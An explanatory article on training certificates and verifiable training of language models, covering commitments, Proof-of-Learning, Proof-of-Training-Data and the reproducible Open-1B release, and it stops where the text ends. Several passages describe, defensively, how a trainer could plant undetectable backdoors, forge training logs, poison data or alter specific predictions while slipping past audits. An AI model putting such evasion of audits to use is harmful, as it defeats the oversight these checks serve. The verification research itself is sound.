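# Verifying that AI models were trained as claimed, and what this does not show about loss, capability or behaviour

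## What a training certificate states and what it leaves out

A training certificate is evidence that someone other than the developer can use to check that a machine-learning model came from a particular training run. The developer declares a recipe (code, data and settings) and provides records of the run or a mathematical proof about it. A verifier, such as a customer, regulator or another researcher, then checks whether the run followed the recipe. In 2026, several groups built training-certificate systems for language models with a billion or more parameters.

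The verifier checks the arithmetic of the training run. Most of these systems don't require anyone to measure how well the finished model predicts, so a run that went badly can pass as easily as one that went well.

### Inside a training run

A language model is a large mathematical function, and the numbers that determine its output are its weights. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Open-1B*, describe a model of that name with 1.61 billion of them. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step. At each step the program takes a batch, a small portion of the training data, and computes the loss, a single number for how badly the current weights predict that batch. For language models the loss usually depends on the probability that the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next: the lower the probability, the higher the loss. The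 program then computes the gradient, which gives the change in loss for a small change in each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's weights. Open-1B trained for 80,957 steps on 400 billion tokens, with about 4.7 million tokens per batch for most of the run.

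Practical training rarely uses this bare rule. The common optimizer AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares, and uses them to compute each update. These averages are part of the optimizer state. Two runs with identical weights but different optimizer states will usually have different weights after the next step. Training also needs random numbers for the starting weights and the order of the data. A program derives them from a seed (42 for Open-1B), so anyone with the same seed and generator can reproduce them.

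A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in the run, often with the optimizer state. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system for auditing fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. It lists what a checkpoint must contain for an auditor to resume a run from it exactly. Besides the weights and the optimizer's averages, the checkpoint needs the state of the random-number generator, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the step counters and the place reached in the data. If any of these is missing, the resumed run can diverge from the original even though the saved weights look plausible.

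The training trace is the full record of a training run (starting weights, batches in order, settings, seeds and intermediate states). Replaying a step means running it again from the trace and comparing the result with the recorded one.

Checking whether training worked takes a separate measurement. The developer computes the model's average loss on data set aside and never used for training. Over Open-1B's run, this held-out loss fell from 6.59 to 2.58. This means the model's uncertainty about the next token fell from that of an even choice among about 730 tokens to that of an even choice among about 13.

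### Fixing the record

A trace that the developer can edit afterwards is weak evidence, so verification schemes begin with a commitment, which is a short value that fixes data or weights without revealing them. Schemes usually compute this value with a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short string, typically 256 bits long. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string, so once the developer has published a file's hash, any later change to the file can be detected.

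A Merkle tree does this for many items at once. Suppose a run used four batches, A to D. The developer hashes each batch, hashes the results for A and B together, does the same for C and D, and hashes those two values into a single root. Publishing the root commits the developer to all four batches. To prove later that C was among them, the developer reveals C, the hash of D and the joint hash of A and B, and the verifier recomputes the root. The number of extra hashes grows with the logarithm of the number of items, so 17 are enough for a record with as many steps as Open-1B's. In the protocol Xia and colleagues propose, the client commits to the dataset through one root and the training provider commits to the record of every step through another.

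*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists other information that a developer can usefully bind to a model file: training scripts, software versions, optimizer settings, seeds, the type of accelerator chip, and start and end times. All of this information can still be false. A developer can hash an invented loss curve as easily as a real one, and the commitment only prevents them from changing the record later. To check whether the record is true, a verifier has to replay training steps or check a proof about them. A zero-knowledge proof allows this without revealing the weights or data.

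### Three statements

"Verified training" can refer to any of these:

1. Execution conformance: the final weights result from running the declared procedure on the committed data with the declared seeds.
2. Outcome: the weights reach loss *v* on held-out data *S*.
3. Serving: the model that answers users' requests has those weights.

Execution conformance comes down to one equation, repeated for every step. Write θₜ for the weights before step *t*, sₜ for the optimizer state, dₜ for the batch and *f* for the declared training step. Then the record must satisfy

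(θₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁) = f(θₜ, sₜ, dₜ)

and the starting weights, the batches and the final weights must match the seeds and commitments. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, count a transition as invalid when this equality fails, and they bound the probability that a record with a given number of invalid transitions gets past their verifier. The set *S* appears nowhere in the condition, and neither does *v*. A verifier can therefore finish the job without running a single test of the model.

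The certificate does involve the training loss, because *f* computes its gradient, and some systems also check the reported loss itself. In one experiment, Xia and colleagues planted a false loss report, which their verifier caught by recomputing the loss. But this check only tests whether the two values match, so a very high loss passes if the recomputation gives the same value.

The outcome statement has a different form. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) write it as v = L(f(S)), where *f* now stands for the finished model with its committed weights and *L* for the chosen measure of loss. They contrast it with the claim that Garg and co-authors worked on in 2023, that a committed model came from running a declared algorithm on a committed dataset. The newer formula leaves out the training data, optimizer and number of steps, and shares almost nothing with the older claim except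 the committed weights.

Neither formula refers to the machine that answers users, so a developer could certify one set of weights and serve another. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of cryptographic tools for AI, remarks that organizations fairly often claim to run one program when others suspect them of running a different one. Someone who downloads the model file can detect a substitution by comparing the file's hash with the certified one, but customers who send questions over the internet don't have the file.

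### Two conforming runs that go wrong

A model with a single weight *w* is enough to show how weakly conformance and quality can be related. The model outputs *w*, the correct answer is 1, and the loss is ½(w − 1)², so the gradient is w − 1. Training starts at w = 0.

In the first run the developer declares a learning rate of 2.5. The first step takes *w* from 0 to 0 − 2.5 × (0 − 1) = 2.5, which overshoots the target. The second step takes it to 2.5 − 2.5 × 1.5 = −1.25, which is further from the target, on the other side.

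In the second run the learning rate is a sensible 0.5, but the declared training data give the answer as −1, so the program minimizes ½(w + 1)². The held-out data give the correct answer, 1.

| Step | Rate 2.5: *w* | Rate 2.5: loss | Wrong label: *w* | Wrong label: training loss | Wrong label: held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.125 | −0.5 | 0.125 | 1.125 |
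| 2 | −1.25 | 2.53 | −0.75 | 0.03 | 1.53 |
| 3 | 4.375 | 5.70 | −0.875 | 0.01 | 1.76 |
| Eventually | no limit | no limit | −1 | 0 | 2 |

Every step in both runs passes verification. A verifier who replays the second step of the high-rate run starts from the recorded 2.5, applies the declared rule and gets −1.25, which matches the record. The step passes even though the loss has more than doubled, because the check does not involve the loss.

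A critical reader of the certificate could have predicted the high-rate run's failure from the declared settings. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives the textbook derivation for a quadratic loss with curvature *a*. Each step multiplies the distance from the optimum by 1 − (learning rate × *a*), so training diverges once *a* exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate. Here *a* is 1, which is above the limit of 0.8, and each step multiplies the distance by −1.5.

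In practice, neural networks can exceed this limit and still train successfully. When Cohen and colleagues trained networks on the full dataset at each step, the curvature rose to the limit and then hovered at or just above it. The loss still fell over the long run, despite short-term fluctuations. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) likewise reports that large-scale training often crosses the limit without becoming unstable. So a declared learning rate that looks too high in theory may be fine, and the auditor has to measure the result to find out.

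A high learning rate is a violation only if the agreement specifies a lower one. Xia and colleagues planted steps at four times the agreed rate in test runs, and their audits rejected those runs. The same steps would have passed if the agreement had named the higher rate.

The wrong-label run is more troubling because its training curve looks excellent. A rule that the training loss must fall would reject the high-rate run but accept this one. Replay doesn't catch the error either, because the verifier compares the batch with the committed data, which contain the same error. Allen and colleagues describe the same limit for programs that fetch information from the web, where a certificate can establish that a weather report came from a named site but not that the report is accurate. Xia and colleagues say their audit does not cover harmful data that the client has committed to.

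### Why a good score cannot replace the record

In the opposite case, a developer hands over w = 1, and the held-out loss is exactly 0. The developer could have produced that weight with one training step at learning rate 1 or by typing it in.

The data are no easier to recover. Suppose the training set held two examples, labelled 0 and 2, and the program averaged their losses. The gradient is ½(w − 0) + ½(w − 2), which equals w − 1, the same as for a single example labelled 1. At any learning rate the two datasets produce the same weights at every step, so a verifier could not tell them apart even with every checkpoint. This is a simple example of what researchers call forging. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) introduced forging as a way to replace the data points in a training log without changing the weights, so that the log still passes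 verification within a small tolerance.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) separates two requirements of execution conformance, and forging shows how they differ. Faithfulness means that running the declared workload produces the claimed result. Uniqueness means that nobody could in practice produce a faithful declaration without running that workload. Both datasets in the example give faithful declarations, so a verifier cannot tell from the step equation alone which one the developer used. Uniqueness requires further restrictions on the developer, some of which apply before training starts.

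The fullest argument against relying on scores comes from work on federated learning, in which several organizations train one model without pooling their data. For example, several hospitals might each train a copy on their own patients' data and send the changed weights to an aggregator, which combines them and sends the result back for another round. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues (2025) treat such a project as a running log of events, sort the checkable claims about it into seven types, and compare 13 published systems.

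| Claim | What a verifier checks | Systems that address it, of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Data binding | The client's update belongs to the dataset it registered | 2 |
| Local training correctness | The update follows from the last checkpoint by the declared rule | 6 |
| Update admissibility | The update keeps within declared limits, for example on size | 5 |
| Freshness | The evidence belongs to this round and is no leftover from an old one | 1 |
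| Correct admission | The aggregator admitted exactly the updates that passed | 2 |
| Correct aggregation | The new checkpoint follows from the admitted updates | 10 |
| Non-equivocation | All participants see the same result | 3 |

People usually judge federated projects by accuracy, cost and resistance to chosen attacks. Rizzini and colleagues argue that such outcome measures are of little use for settling disputes or for auditing when the participants distrust one another. For example, if the shared model performs poorly and one hospital accuses another of sending junk updates, the accuracy figure doesn't show who did what. Nor does high accuracy show that everyone followed the protocol.

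The survey lists accuracy only when participants make it a condition of admission. One surveyed system, VerifBFL, comes close to this by having clients prove that their update reaches a given accuracy. The survey classes this as checking a proxy for training, which seems right because the proof doesn't show how the client reached that accuracy. Limits on the size of an update are weaker still, because a client can make up an update within the limits without doing any training.

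They also cite a 2022 theorem by Shafi Goldwasser and co-authors. It states that an untrusted trainer can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's output, so that no efficient test can tell the model from an honestly trained one. If so, adding more tests will not rule out a backdoor. A conformance check forces the trainer to put the backdoor into the declared code, data or random numbers. An inspector can examine these but may still miss it. Rizzini and colleagues concede that poisoning remains possible even when data binding and local training correctness both hold, as in the wrong-label run but on a larger scale.

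### Who wants such evidence

In the most ordinary case, a client pays someone else to fine-tune a model. The provider may skip updates, change the settings or make up the records, and Xia and colleagues point out that a delivered model with a plausible loss curve doesn't rule any of this out. The client can usually test the model's quality but has no way to see whether the provider followed the procedure it paid for. Even if the training passes an audit, the client should still test the model, because Xia and colleagues say that a passed audit does not establish the final model's quality.

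For researchers, the score itself is in doubt. Liu and Sharma, who put submissions to one machine-learning conference at 60,000 in a year, blame stalled progress on unequal baselines and undeclared interventions. A model trained on the test questions will also do well on the test. Liu and Sharma's certificates let a reader ask whether a given piece of data was used in training, so that a good result can count as evidence for the method.

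Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) argue in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that testing a model from the outside is of limited value to regulators, because a developer can hide what the model is able to do. An auditor who knows that the training data included texts on writing cyber-exploits knows to test for that ability, but a developer who reports its own data can lie. Owners of copyrighted or private material also want to know what a model was trained on, as *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) notes, and developers want to be able to prove that their data were lawful.

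Rival states might need evidence about training the most and also find it the hardest to provide. Choi and colleagues note that countries building militarily significant AI may not believe each other's claims, which makes limits hard to agree on. One proposal, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), is to re-run parts of a declared workload in a data center that both sides trust, to confirm that the chips did what their owner reported. For that purpose, access to the code matters far more than held-out loss. The same work warns that by the time states need such checks, the code may be among the most sensitive information a government has, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons.

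## Proof-of-Learning and Proof-of-Training-Data: checking a log of the run

Two schemes, from 2021 and 2023, established the practice of having a developer keep a log of the training run, an early form of the training trace, and a verifier re-run selected parts of it. Neither scheme requires the model to perform well. Researchers have since replaced much of the technique used in these schemes, but newer systems keep the same basic arrangement.

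### Proving who did the work

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) mainly addresses disputes over ownership. If someone steals a model and claims to have trained it, the final weights cannot settle the dispute because both parties have them. But the real trainer also has the intermediate weights and a record of the random choices made during training, which a thief would have to reconstruct. The same evidence would help a developer who spreads training over other people's machines check that each machine did its share correctly.

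The trainer logs the weights at regular intervals, the examples in each batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. The trainer then encrypts the log for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp, so nobody else can copy it and claim to have been first.

The verifier first checks the starting weights, because a thief might present stolen weights as a lucky random start. Developers normally draw starting weights from a known distribution, such as a normal one centred on zero. The verifier uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to measure how well the weights in each layer fit that distribution. Even slightly trained weights fail this test. When Jia and colleagues trained two image classifiers, at least one layer failed after an average of seven steps in the smaller network and after one step in the larger, when both networks were still barely better than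 guessing. A trainer who started from an existing model has to supply a log of that model's training too.

Next, the verifier replays the intervals in which the weights changed most. Honest updates tend to be small, whereas a log that joins two unrelated runs contains a large jump. One of the test runs had 200 epochs (passes through the training data) of 390 steps each. Replaying 200 steps chosen at random would have only a 1 in 390 chance of finding a single jump. Replaying the largest step of each epoch takes the same amount of work, and in the experiments the jump was far larger than any honest step.

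The verifier accepts the log if the starting weights pass, the data match their hashes and every replayed interval satisfies

distance(replayed weights, recorded weights) ≤ δ

where δ is a tolerance set in advance. None of these conditions involves a loss or an accuracy. The paper does say that an honest log should pass if the trainer continued until the model converged, but no step of the verification algorithm checks for convergence. Jia and colleagues write that a log can prove ownership of "any effortful attempt" at learning a model, which includes a failed one. They mention periodic performance tests only as an optional extra for spotting suspicious logs, since very large updates would probably damage the model.

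Other researchers were already working on ways to check the outcome of training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) contrasts Proof-of-Learning with a 2021 method by Shafi Goldwasser and co-authors, in which a verifier with little computing power tests whether a model's loss is low compared with that of the best possible model.

Proof-of-Learning was meant to make cheating take at least as much computation as training. Jia and colleagues supported this with experiments, but their argument depended on a conjecture that working backwards from a finished model takes at least as much computation as training it. Later work found that a log can pass the check even if it doesn't come from an honest run, and a provable guarantee would need a better theory of optimization.

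### How close is close enough

The verifier needs a tolerance because two chips can give slightly different results for the same training step. They may add long lists of numbers in different orders, and rounding makes the totals differ. Training then amplifies the differences.

Jia and colleagues measured this error on a scale where 1 is the distance between two models trained independently on the same task. For the smaller network, replaying a single step gave an error of about 0.001. Replaying the entire run from the same starting weights, with the same batches, gave 0.955, so the repeat ended almost as far from the original as an independently trained model would. A software mode that removes some of the randomness cut this to 0.569, but it slowed training and reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point. It did not help with the larger network. The verifier therefore replays short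 intervals and sets δ above the largest error an honest log would produce but well below 1.

The right value of δ depends on the hardware, the network, the data, the length of the interval and the training settings. When Jia and colleagues raised the learning rate to 1, the replay error increased sharply, probably because unstable training amplifies tiny differences. An unstable run can therefore be harder to verify. But the replay error doesn't measure the quality of a run, because the verifier calibrates δ to the declared settings and a bad run can be stable, as the wrong-label run in the previous section was.

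*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) still uses a distance tolerance, for networks with up to about 500,000 weights. It divides the replay error by the distance the weights moved during the replay. If a replay takes a single weight from 0 to 10 and the log gives 9.9 as the end point, the ratio is 0.1 / 10 = 0.01. To set the tolerance, the verifier replays parts of its own honest run and multiplies the largest ratio by ten.

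For one type of image network, this procedure gave tolerances from 0.05 to 0.84. At 0.84, a recorded end point of 2 would pass in the example, although the weight should have moved five times as far. In practice, one 50-step segment passed even though the trainer had computed only 35 of its steps. But the same check also rejected about 3% of honest runs on that type of network, and a tighter tolerance would reject more.

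A single distance can also hide a change that affects only a few weights. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) instead compare gradients and check the whole spread of differences against limits measured in honest runs on different chips. They tested both methods against a provider trying to change particular predictions. Some attempts passed the Proof-of-Learning check even when it replayed one step at a time, while none passed OVIG with intervals of 2,000 steps. The manipulation could leave overall benchmark scores almost unchanged.

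### From the work done to the data used

A verifier may care less about who trained a model than about what data it was trained on. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposed using Proof-of-Learning to check this. A trust that manages public data would ask a developer for the log of its training run, to check that the developer had not also trained on a private collection.

Later that year, Choi and colleagues gave the problem a formal definition under the name Proof-of-Training-Data. A developer has trained weights W* on a dataset D* and hands over a log. The protocol has to meet two conditions:

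- If the log is true, the verifier accepts it with probability at least 1 − a.
- If the developer names a different dataset D, the verifier rejects the log with probability at least 1 − b, whatever feasible method the developer used to produce it.

Both *a* and *b* must be well below one half. The second condition is much stricter than anything in Proof-of-Learning, which only has to stop cheats that cost less than training. Stopping only those cheats would not be enough between rival states, since a government might pay more than the cost of a training run to hide what went into it. Choi and colleagues offered a set of heuristic checks and tested them against known attacks, but did not claim that these checks met their definition.

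One check limits the developer's choices before training begins. The developer hashes every example, combines the hashes with a random number and hashes the result to get a seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one example changes the seed, which gives unrelated starting weights and a different data order. This makes it very hard to find a second dataset that would produce the same model through honest training, which is the uniqueness requirement from the previous section. The verifier can also recompute the starting weights instead of testing whether they look random.

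The main statistical check uses the fact that a model briefly memorizes what it has just seen. Choi and colleagues define

memorization = average loss on held-out data − loss on this example

If the held-out average is 3.0 and the loss on a particular text is 2.9, the score is 0.1. The score should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on that text and then fade. If the developer made up the checkpoint, the jump will be missing or in the wrong place.

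This check uses held-out loss only as a baseline. If the model were much worse, with losses of 4.0 and 3.9, the score would still be 0.1. The full protocol also tracks held-out loss over the run and replays any segment where it changes suddenly, but sets no upper limit on the loss.

The same effect gives an upper limit on how much declared data the developer skipped. The verifier finds the 10% of held-out texts whose memorization scores rose least during a segment, and uses the largest rise among them as a cutoff. Texts the model trained on should rarely fall below the cutoff, while about 10% of skipped texts should, as with held-out texts. If 5% of the declared texts fall below it, the developer can have skipped at most about half of the declared texts (5% / 10% = 0.5).

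Choi and colleagues tested these ideas on a 124-million-weight GPT-2 that they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They also used published checkpoints of three Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. On average, memorization peaked at the right checkpoint. The pattern was clearer in larger models, and near the end of training it was faint in the smallest Pythia model but still clear in the largest. With 1% of the data, the test on GPT-2 could distinguish a complete segment from one missing 5% of its data.

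The checks take little computation because they only compute losses. For each segment, the verifier needs four sets of losses, each on 1% as many texts as the segment contains. Computing a loss takes about a third as much computation as training on the same text, so the total is 4 × 1% × 1/3, or about 1.3% of the original computation, plus the computation for any replay.

Undeclared extra data are much harder to catch, because the verifier cannot test for memorization of a text it doesn't know about. When Choi and colleagues added 50% more web text to one segment, the memorization test did not detect it, but the weights moved noticeably further than in neighbouring segments. Adding just 5% computer code had a similar effect on the weights. A small addition to a few segments would still escape all the checks, so Choi and colleagues say the method cannot yet detect copyright violations or backdoors.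 Donaghy and colleagues make the same criticism of both older schemes, since a few data points can be enough for a backdoor.

The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, because the data do not exist before training starts. The verifier must see the data, weights and code, and Choi and colleagues add that it needs hardware that can reproduce segments of the run, though not bit for bit. Evidence of memorization does not show that the developer followed the declared procedure. Su and colleagues point out that a provider can use plausible data and still skip work or change the arithmetic.

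### What an auditor learns from the data

Choi and colleagues wanted auditors to use the verified data to decide what to test, as in the earlier example of texts on writing cyber-exploits. An auditor might also find undeclared images, which would be a reason to test whether the model can interpret pictures. The total amount of data also matters if a law applies only to models whose training runs exceed a certain size.

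This is a good argument for deciding what to test for, but it gives the auditor little basis for predicting the results. Suppose two developers train on the same collection, including the same exploit texts, but one uses a sensible learning rate and the other declares a rate so high that the model never learns to write a sentence. Both can truthfully prove what data they used, and the auditor has the same reason to test both models for exploit-writing, but will learn that the second model is useless only by running the test.

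Inferring that a model lacks an ability because certain data was left out of its training is riskier. In their list of possible uses, Choi and colleagues describe a developer who wants to avoid scrutiny by claiming that a model lacks some ability because it was trained only on approved data. Even if the claim about the data is true, the conclusion follows only if the approved data cannot produce the ability. A model trained on enough ordinary programming and security documentation might be able to write an exploit even if its training data contained none. The protocol provides no evidence about whether it can. The protocol also easily misses small additions to the training data, so the developer's claim about the data may be false.

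The same gap affects data meant to make a model safer. The memorization test can support a developer's claim to have trained on examples of refusing dangerous requests, but someone still has to make such requests to see whether the model refuses them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* distinguishes verification, which checks compliance with a requirement, from assessment, which evaluates performance and capabilities. An auditor can therefore add tests based on verified data, but should be very reluctant to drop any because of it.

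### What has replaced them

The most direct successor is exact replay, which allows no tolerance. Donaghy and colleagues arranged Open-1B's training so that different kinds of hardware give identical results, and any difference counts as a failure. Systems such as SciCheck and OVIG still allow a tolerance because their designers did not want to require this of the hardware.

The choice of intervals to check has changed too. Xia and colleagues concentrate on large updates, an idea they credit to Proof-of-Learning, but they also sample the rest of the run at random. The provider must seal its records before learning which steps the auditor will check.

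*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) replaces the open log with zero-knowledge proofs for auditors who are not allowed to see the data. One simulated case limited medical texts to 5% of each epoch, and the auditor confirmed this in under 200 milliseconds without access to the raw examples. Copyright owners usually have neither a log nor a proof. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) offers them a way to look for signs of their texts in a model's outputs, using models' tendency to predict training text better than unseen text.

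## Open-1B: a model whose every training step can be replayed

Gensyn, a company that builds tools for running machine learning on other people's computers, released Open-1B in September 2026. Donaghy and colleagues published its final weights, training data and code, along with a hash for every step, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a program for replaying steps. These records cover all of its pretraining, from random weights to the final checkpoint. Xia and colleagues have also replayed steps bit for bit, on models of 7 to 14 billion weights, but only in fine-tuning runs of 300 steps.

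### Why two chips disagree

Proof-of-Learning needed a tolerance because rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it first adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again after rounding. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

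A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among thousands of parallel lanes, and different GPUs split it differently. Matrix multiplications, which make up most of the work of training, consist of such sums. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained models on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same seed, software version and data order, and the weights still diverged. They note that such models can have similar overall accuracy but give very different predictions. A mismatch in the weights therefore doesn't show that one model is worse.

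Gensyn's solution is RepOps, a library of mathematical operations that Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Verde*. Each entry in a matrix product is a separate sum, so a GPU can compute many entries at once and in any order. RepOps keeps this parallelism but adds the terms within each entry in the same order on every chip.

Even with the order fixed, chips can give different results because they round differently. Some compute *a* × *b* + *c* as a single operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. With three significant digits, 1.11 × 1.11 − 1.23 gives 0.0021 if the chip rounds once, but 0 if it rounds twice, because the product is rounded from 1.2321 to 1.23 before the subtraction. RepOps avoids this difference by always rounding twice.

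Chips also differ in how they handle numbers extremely close to zero. Apple's GPUs replace them with zero, while ordinary processors and Nvidia's GPUs keep them by default. RepOps replaces them with zero on every chip, because a common rule has to work on the least capable one.

Each platform also has its own random number generator, so the same seed gives different sequences on an Nvidia GPU and an Apple one. RepOps instead computes the random number at position *i* directly from the seed and *i*, so the number is the same regardless of which chip computes it or how many lanes share the work.

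Most machine-learning software already has a deterministic mode, but this only makes a computation repeat exactly on the same machine. According to Gensyn's documentation, Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips would still give different outputs in that mode. An outside auditor needs bitwise reproducibility, which means getting the same bits on different hardware, and even this holds only for a fixed version of the software. An update to Gensyn's tool for running finished models changed the bits that one operation produced, and some older receipts no longer pass verification with the current version. Auditors of a training run would likewise need to keep the software version that matches its record.

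### Rounding logs and refereed disputes

Srivastava and colleagues had used a different method to get identical weights. Their trainer computes with more digits than the model needs and rounds after each layer, which removes most differences between chips. Differences can remain when a value is close to a rounding boundary. If values are rounded to whole numbers, 2.4999 on the trainer's chip becomes 2, while 2.5001 on the auditor's becomes 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded these values, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

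This gave identical weights on all three GPU types, both for an image classifier with 23 million weights and for a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long. The language model's log was about 20 megabytes per step, although the auditor needed only about 20 of the recorded choices. A dishonest trainer can still try different rounding choices and keep the model it likes best. All of these models still come from the declared data and settings, so Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer could not plant an arbitrary backdoor this way.

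Verde is a procedure for settling disputes when honest parties can expect identical results. A client gives the same job to two or more providers and compares their answers. If the answers differ, a referee asks the providers for hashes of their checkpoints and finds the first interval in which they disagree. The providers re-run that interval with more closely spaced checkpoints, and this repeats until the referee has found the first training step where they disagree. With 20 checkpoints at each level, the providers repeat a little over 5% of the run (1/20 + 1/400 + …). The referee then compares hashes within the step to find the first operation with different results. Often the referee only has to re-run that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources the model needs.

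Verde guarantees the right answer if at least one provider is honest. If all of them submit the same false result, there is no dispute and the client accepts it. The method of Srivastava and colleagues also needs one honest auditor, who must be willing to repeat the training. Open-1B instead lets anyone check a small part of the run without asking the developer for anything.

### Replaying 48 chips on one

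Gensyn trained Open-1B on 48 H100 GPUs, with eight in each of six machines. To replay a step on one computer, an auditor needs the same text in the same order, but ordinary training software arranges the text differently when the number of GPUs changes. In Open-1B, the seed and the list of data files determine a single sequence of text windows, each 4,097 tokens long. With *R* GPUs, window *m* goes to the GPU whose number is the remainder when *m* is divided by *R*. Window 30 goes to GPU 30 in a cluster of 48 and to GPU 6 in a cluster of 8, but it belongs to the same training step in both.

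The replay program then computes the gradient for each GPU's share of the batch in turn. It adds the gradients in the order the cluster used, first one after another within each machine, then the machines' totals in a fixed pattern of pairs. When averaging, some chips divide by 3 and others multiply by a rounded value of ⅓, so the program always multiplies for consistency. At the end of the step, it has new weights and a new hash to compare with the published one.

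The published hashes cover the batches, weights, gradients and optimizer state at every step, and the whole run ends in a single hash. This final hash is only a commitment, and the proof requires replaying the steps that lead to it. Donaghy and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write that the hash "definitively proves that the model was trained exactly as declared."

### How much of the run anyone has checked

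Replaying the whole run on one machine is impractical. At the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured on eight H100s, a single H100 would need about 16 minutes for a typical step and about two and a half years for all 80,957. They propose sharing the work among many volunteers, each of whom certifies a few steps on an Nvidia GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor. Most steps fall between two checkpoints, so a volunteer must replay everything from the earlier checkpoint up to the chosen step. That could take more than a day even on an H100, and much longer on a laptop.

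Donaghy and colleagues do not report how many steps volunteers have replayed. The checks they do report came from six interruptions during training. Each time, the run restarted from the latest checkpoint, and they compared the hashes of the repeated steps with the earlier ones. If Gensyn saved checkpoints every 100 steps, as in the release, these comparisons covered at most about 600 steps, or 0.7% of the run. Gensyn also made the comparisons itself, on the cluster that was training the model, so they are better evidence that the training was deterministic than that other people can reproduce it on their own hardware.

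The release makes a complete audit possible, but there is no published evidence that anyone has done one. Until someone does, a false step could escape a partial check, and the chance of that depends on how many steps are false and how auditors choose which ones to re-run. Anyone who relies on other people's audits must also trust that they really re-ran the steps. But anyone can check a reported mismatch by re-running that step.

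Auditors also depend on Gensyn's software, RepOps. Donaghy and colleagues describe it as proprietary, and an auditor who can't inspect its source code has to trust that it does the declared arithmetic. If the training and replay programs contain the same error or hidden feature, their hashes will still match. An independent implementation, written from a public description of the rules, would be a much better test.

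### The price in speed

Donaghy and colleagues estimate that reproducible training takes about five times as long as optimized training with PyTorch, the most widely used training software. On the full cluster, PyTorch processed 1.136 million tokens per second and Gensyn's software processed 217,500. But those measurements leave out the hashing, which added about six seconds to each step of the released run and reduced the speed to 169,400 tokens per second. This makes the auditable run 6.7 times slower than PyTorch.

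Gensyn did most of the matrix multiplications with 8-bit integers, while the PyTorch version used 16-bit numbers. Without this change, training would have been even slower. With 16-bit numbers, RepOps ran almost nine times slower than PyTorch on the same cluster. Arun and colleagues had earlier measured a much smaller slowdown, 67% more time for a one-billion-weight Llama model on a single A100. But they compared RepOps with ordinary 32-bit training, which makes poor use of such a chip.

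The slowdown limited how much Gensyn could train the model. Training took 27.8 days, excluding interruptions. At its measured speed, PyTorch would have processed the same 400 billion tokens in about four days, or about 2.7 trillion tokens in 27.8 days.

### What the release reports about quality

Donaghy and colleagues measured the held-out loss on the same text throughout the run. It fell at every reported milestone, from 3.09 after 10 billion tokens to 2.70 after 100 billion and 2.58 at the end. The training loss was a poorer guide to convergence because the mixture of text varied from batch to batch. It reached 2.56 after 150 billion tokens, rose to 2.66 after 250 billion and ended at 2.60. They therefore based every statement about convergence on the held-out loss.

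After the first 5 billion tokens, the held-out loss roughly followed

L(T) ≈ 3.44 × T^(−0.050)

where *T* is the number of training tokens in billions. Doubling the tokens multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.050), or about 0.966, so each doubling lowered it by only 3.4%.

They also compared Open-1B with OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size trained on 4 trillion tokens, ten times as many as Open-1B. The table shows some of the scores in percent, along with the score expected from guessing on the multiple-choice tests.

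| Test | Open-1B | OLMo 2 1B | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25.9 | 26.9 | 25 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 48.6 | 67.5 | 25 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 54.1 | 67.8 | 50 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.2 | 26.1 | about 25 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 30.0 | 50.1 | – |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.5 | 3.3 | – |
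| Average of all ten tests | 25.4 | 31.9 | – |

Open-1B is clearly the weaker model overall, despite a higher score in school science. Donaghy and colleagues blame its shorter training, which they attribute to the slowdown and their limited resources. The 8-bit arithmetic may also have had an effect. When they trained the same architecture on the same batches with 16-bit PyTorch, the training loss gradually drifted about 0.2 away from Open-1B's.

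The hashes don't include these results, so a replay would still match if Open-1B had scored no better than chance on every test. Two faults during development illustrate this.

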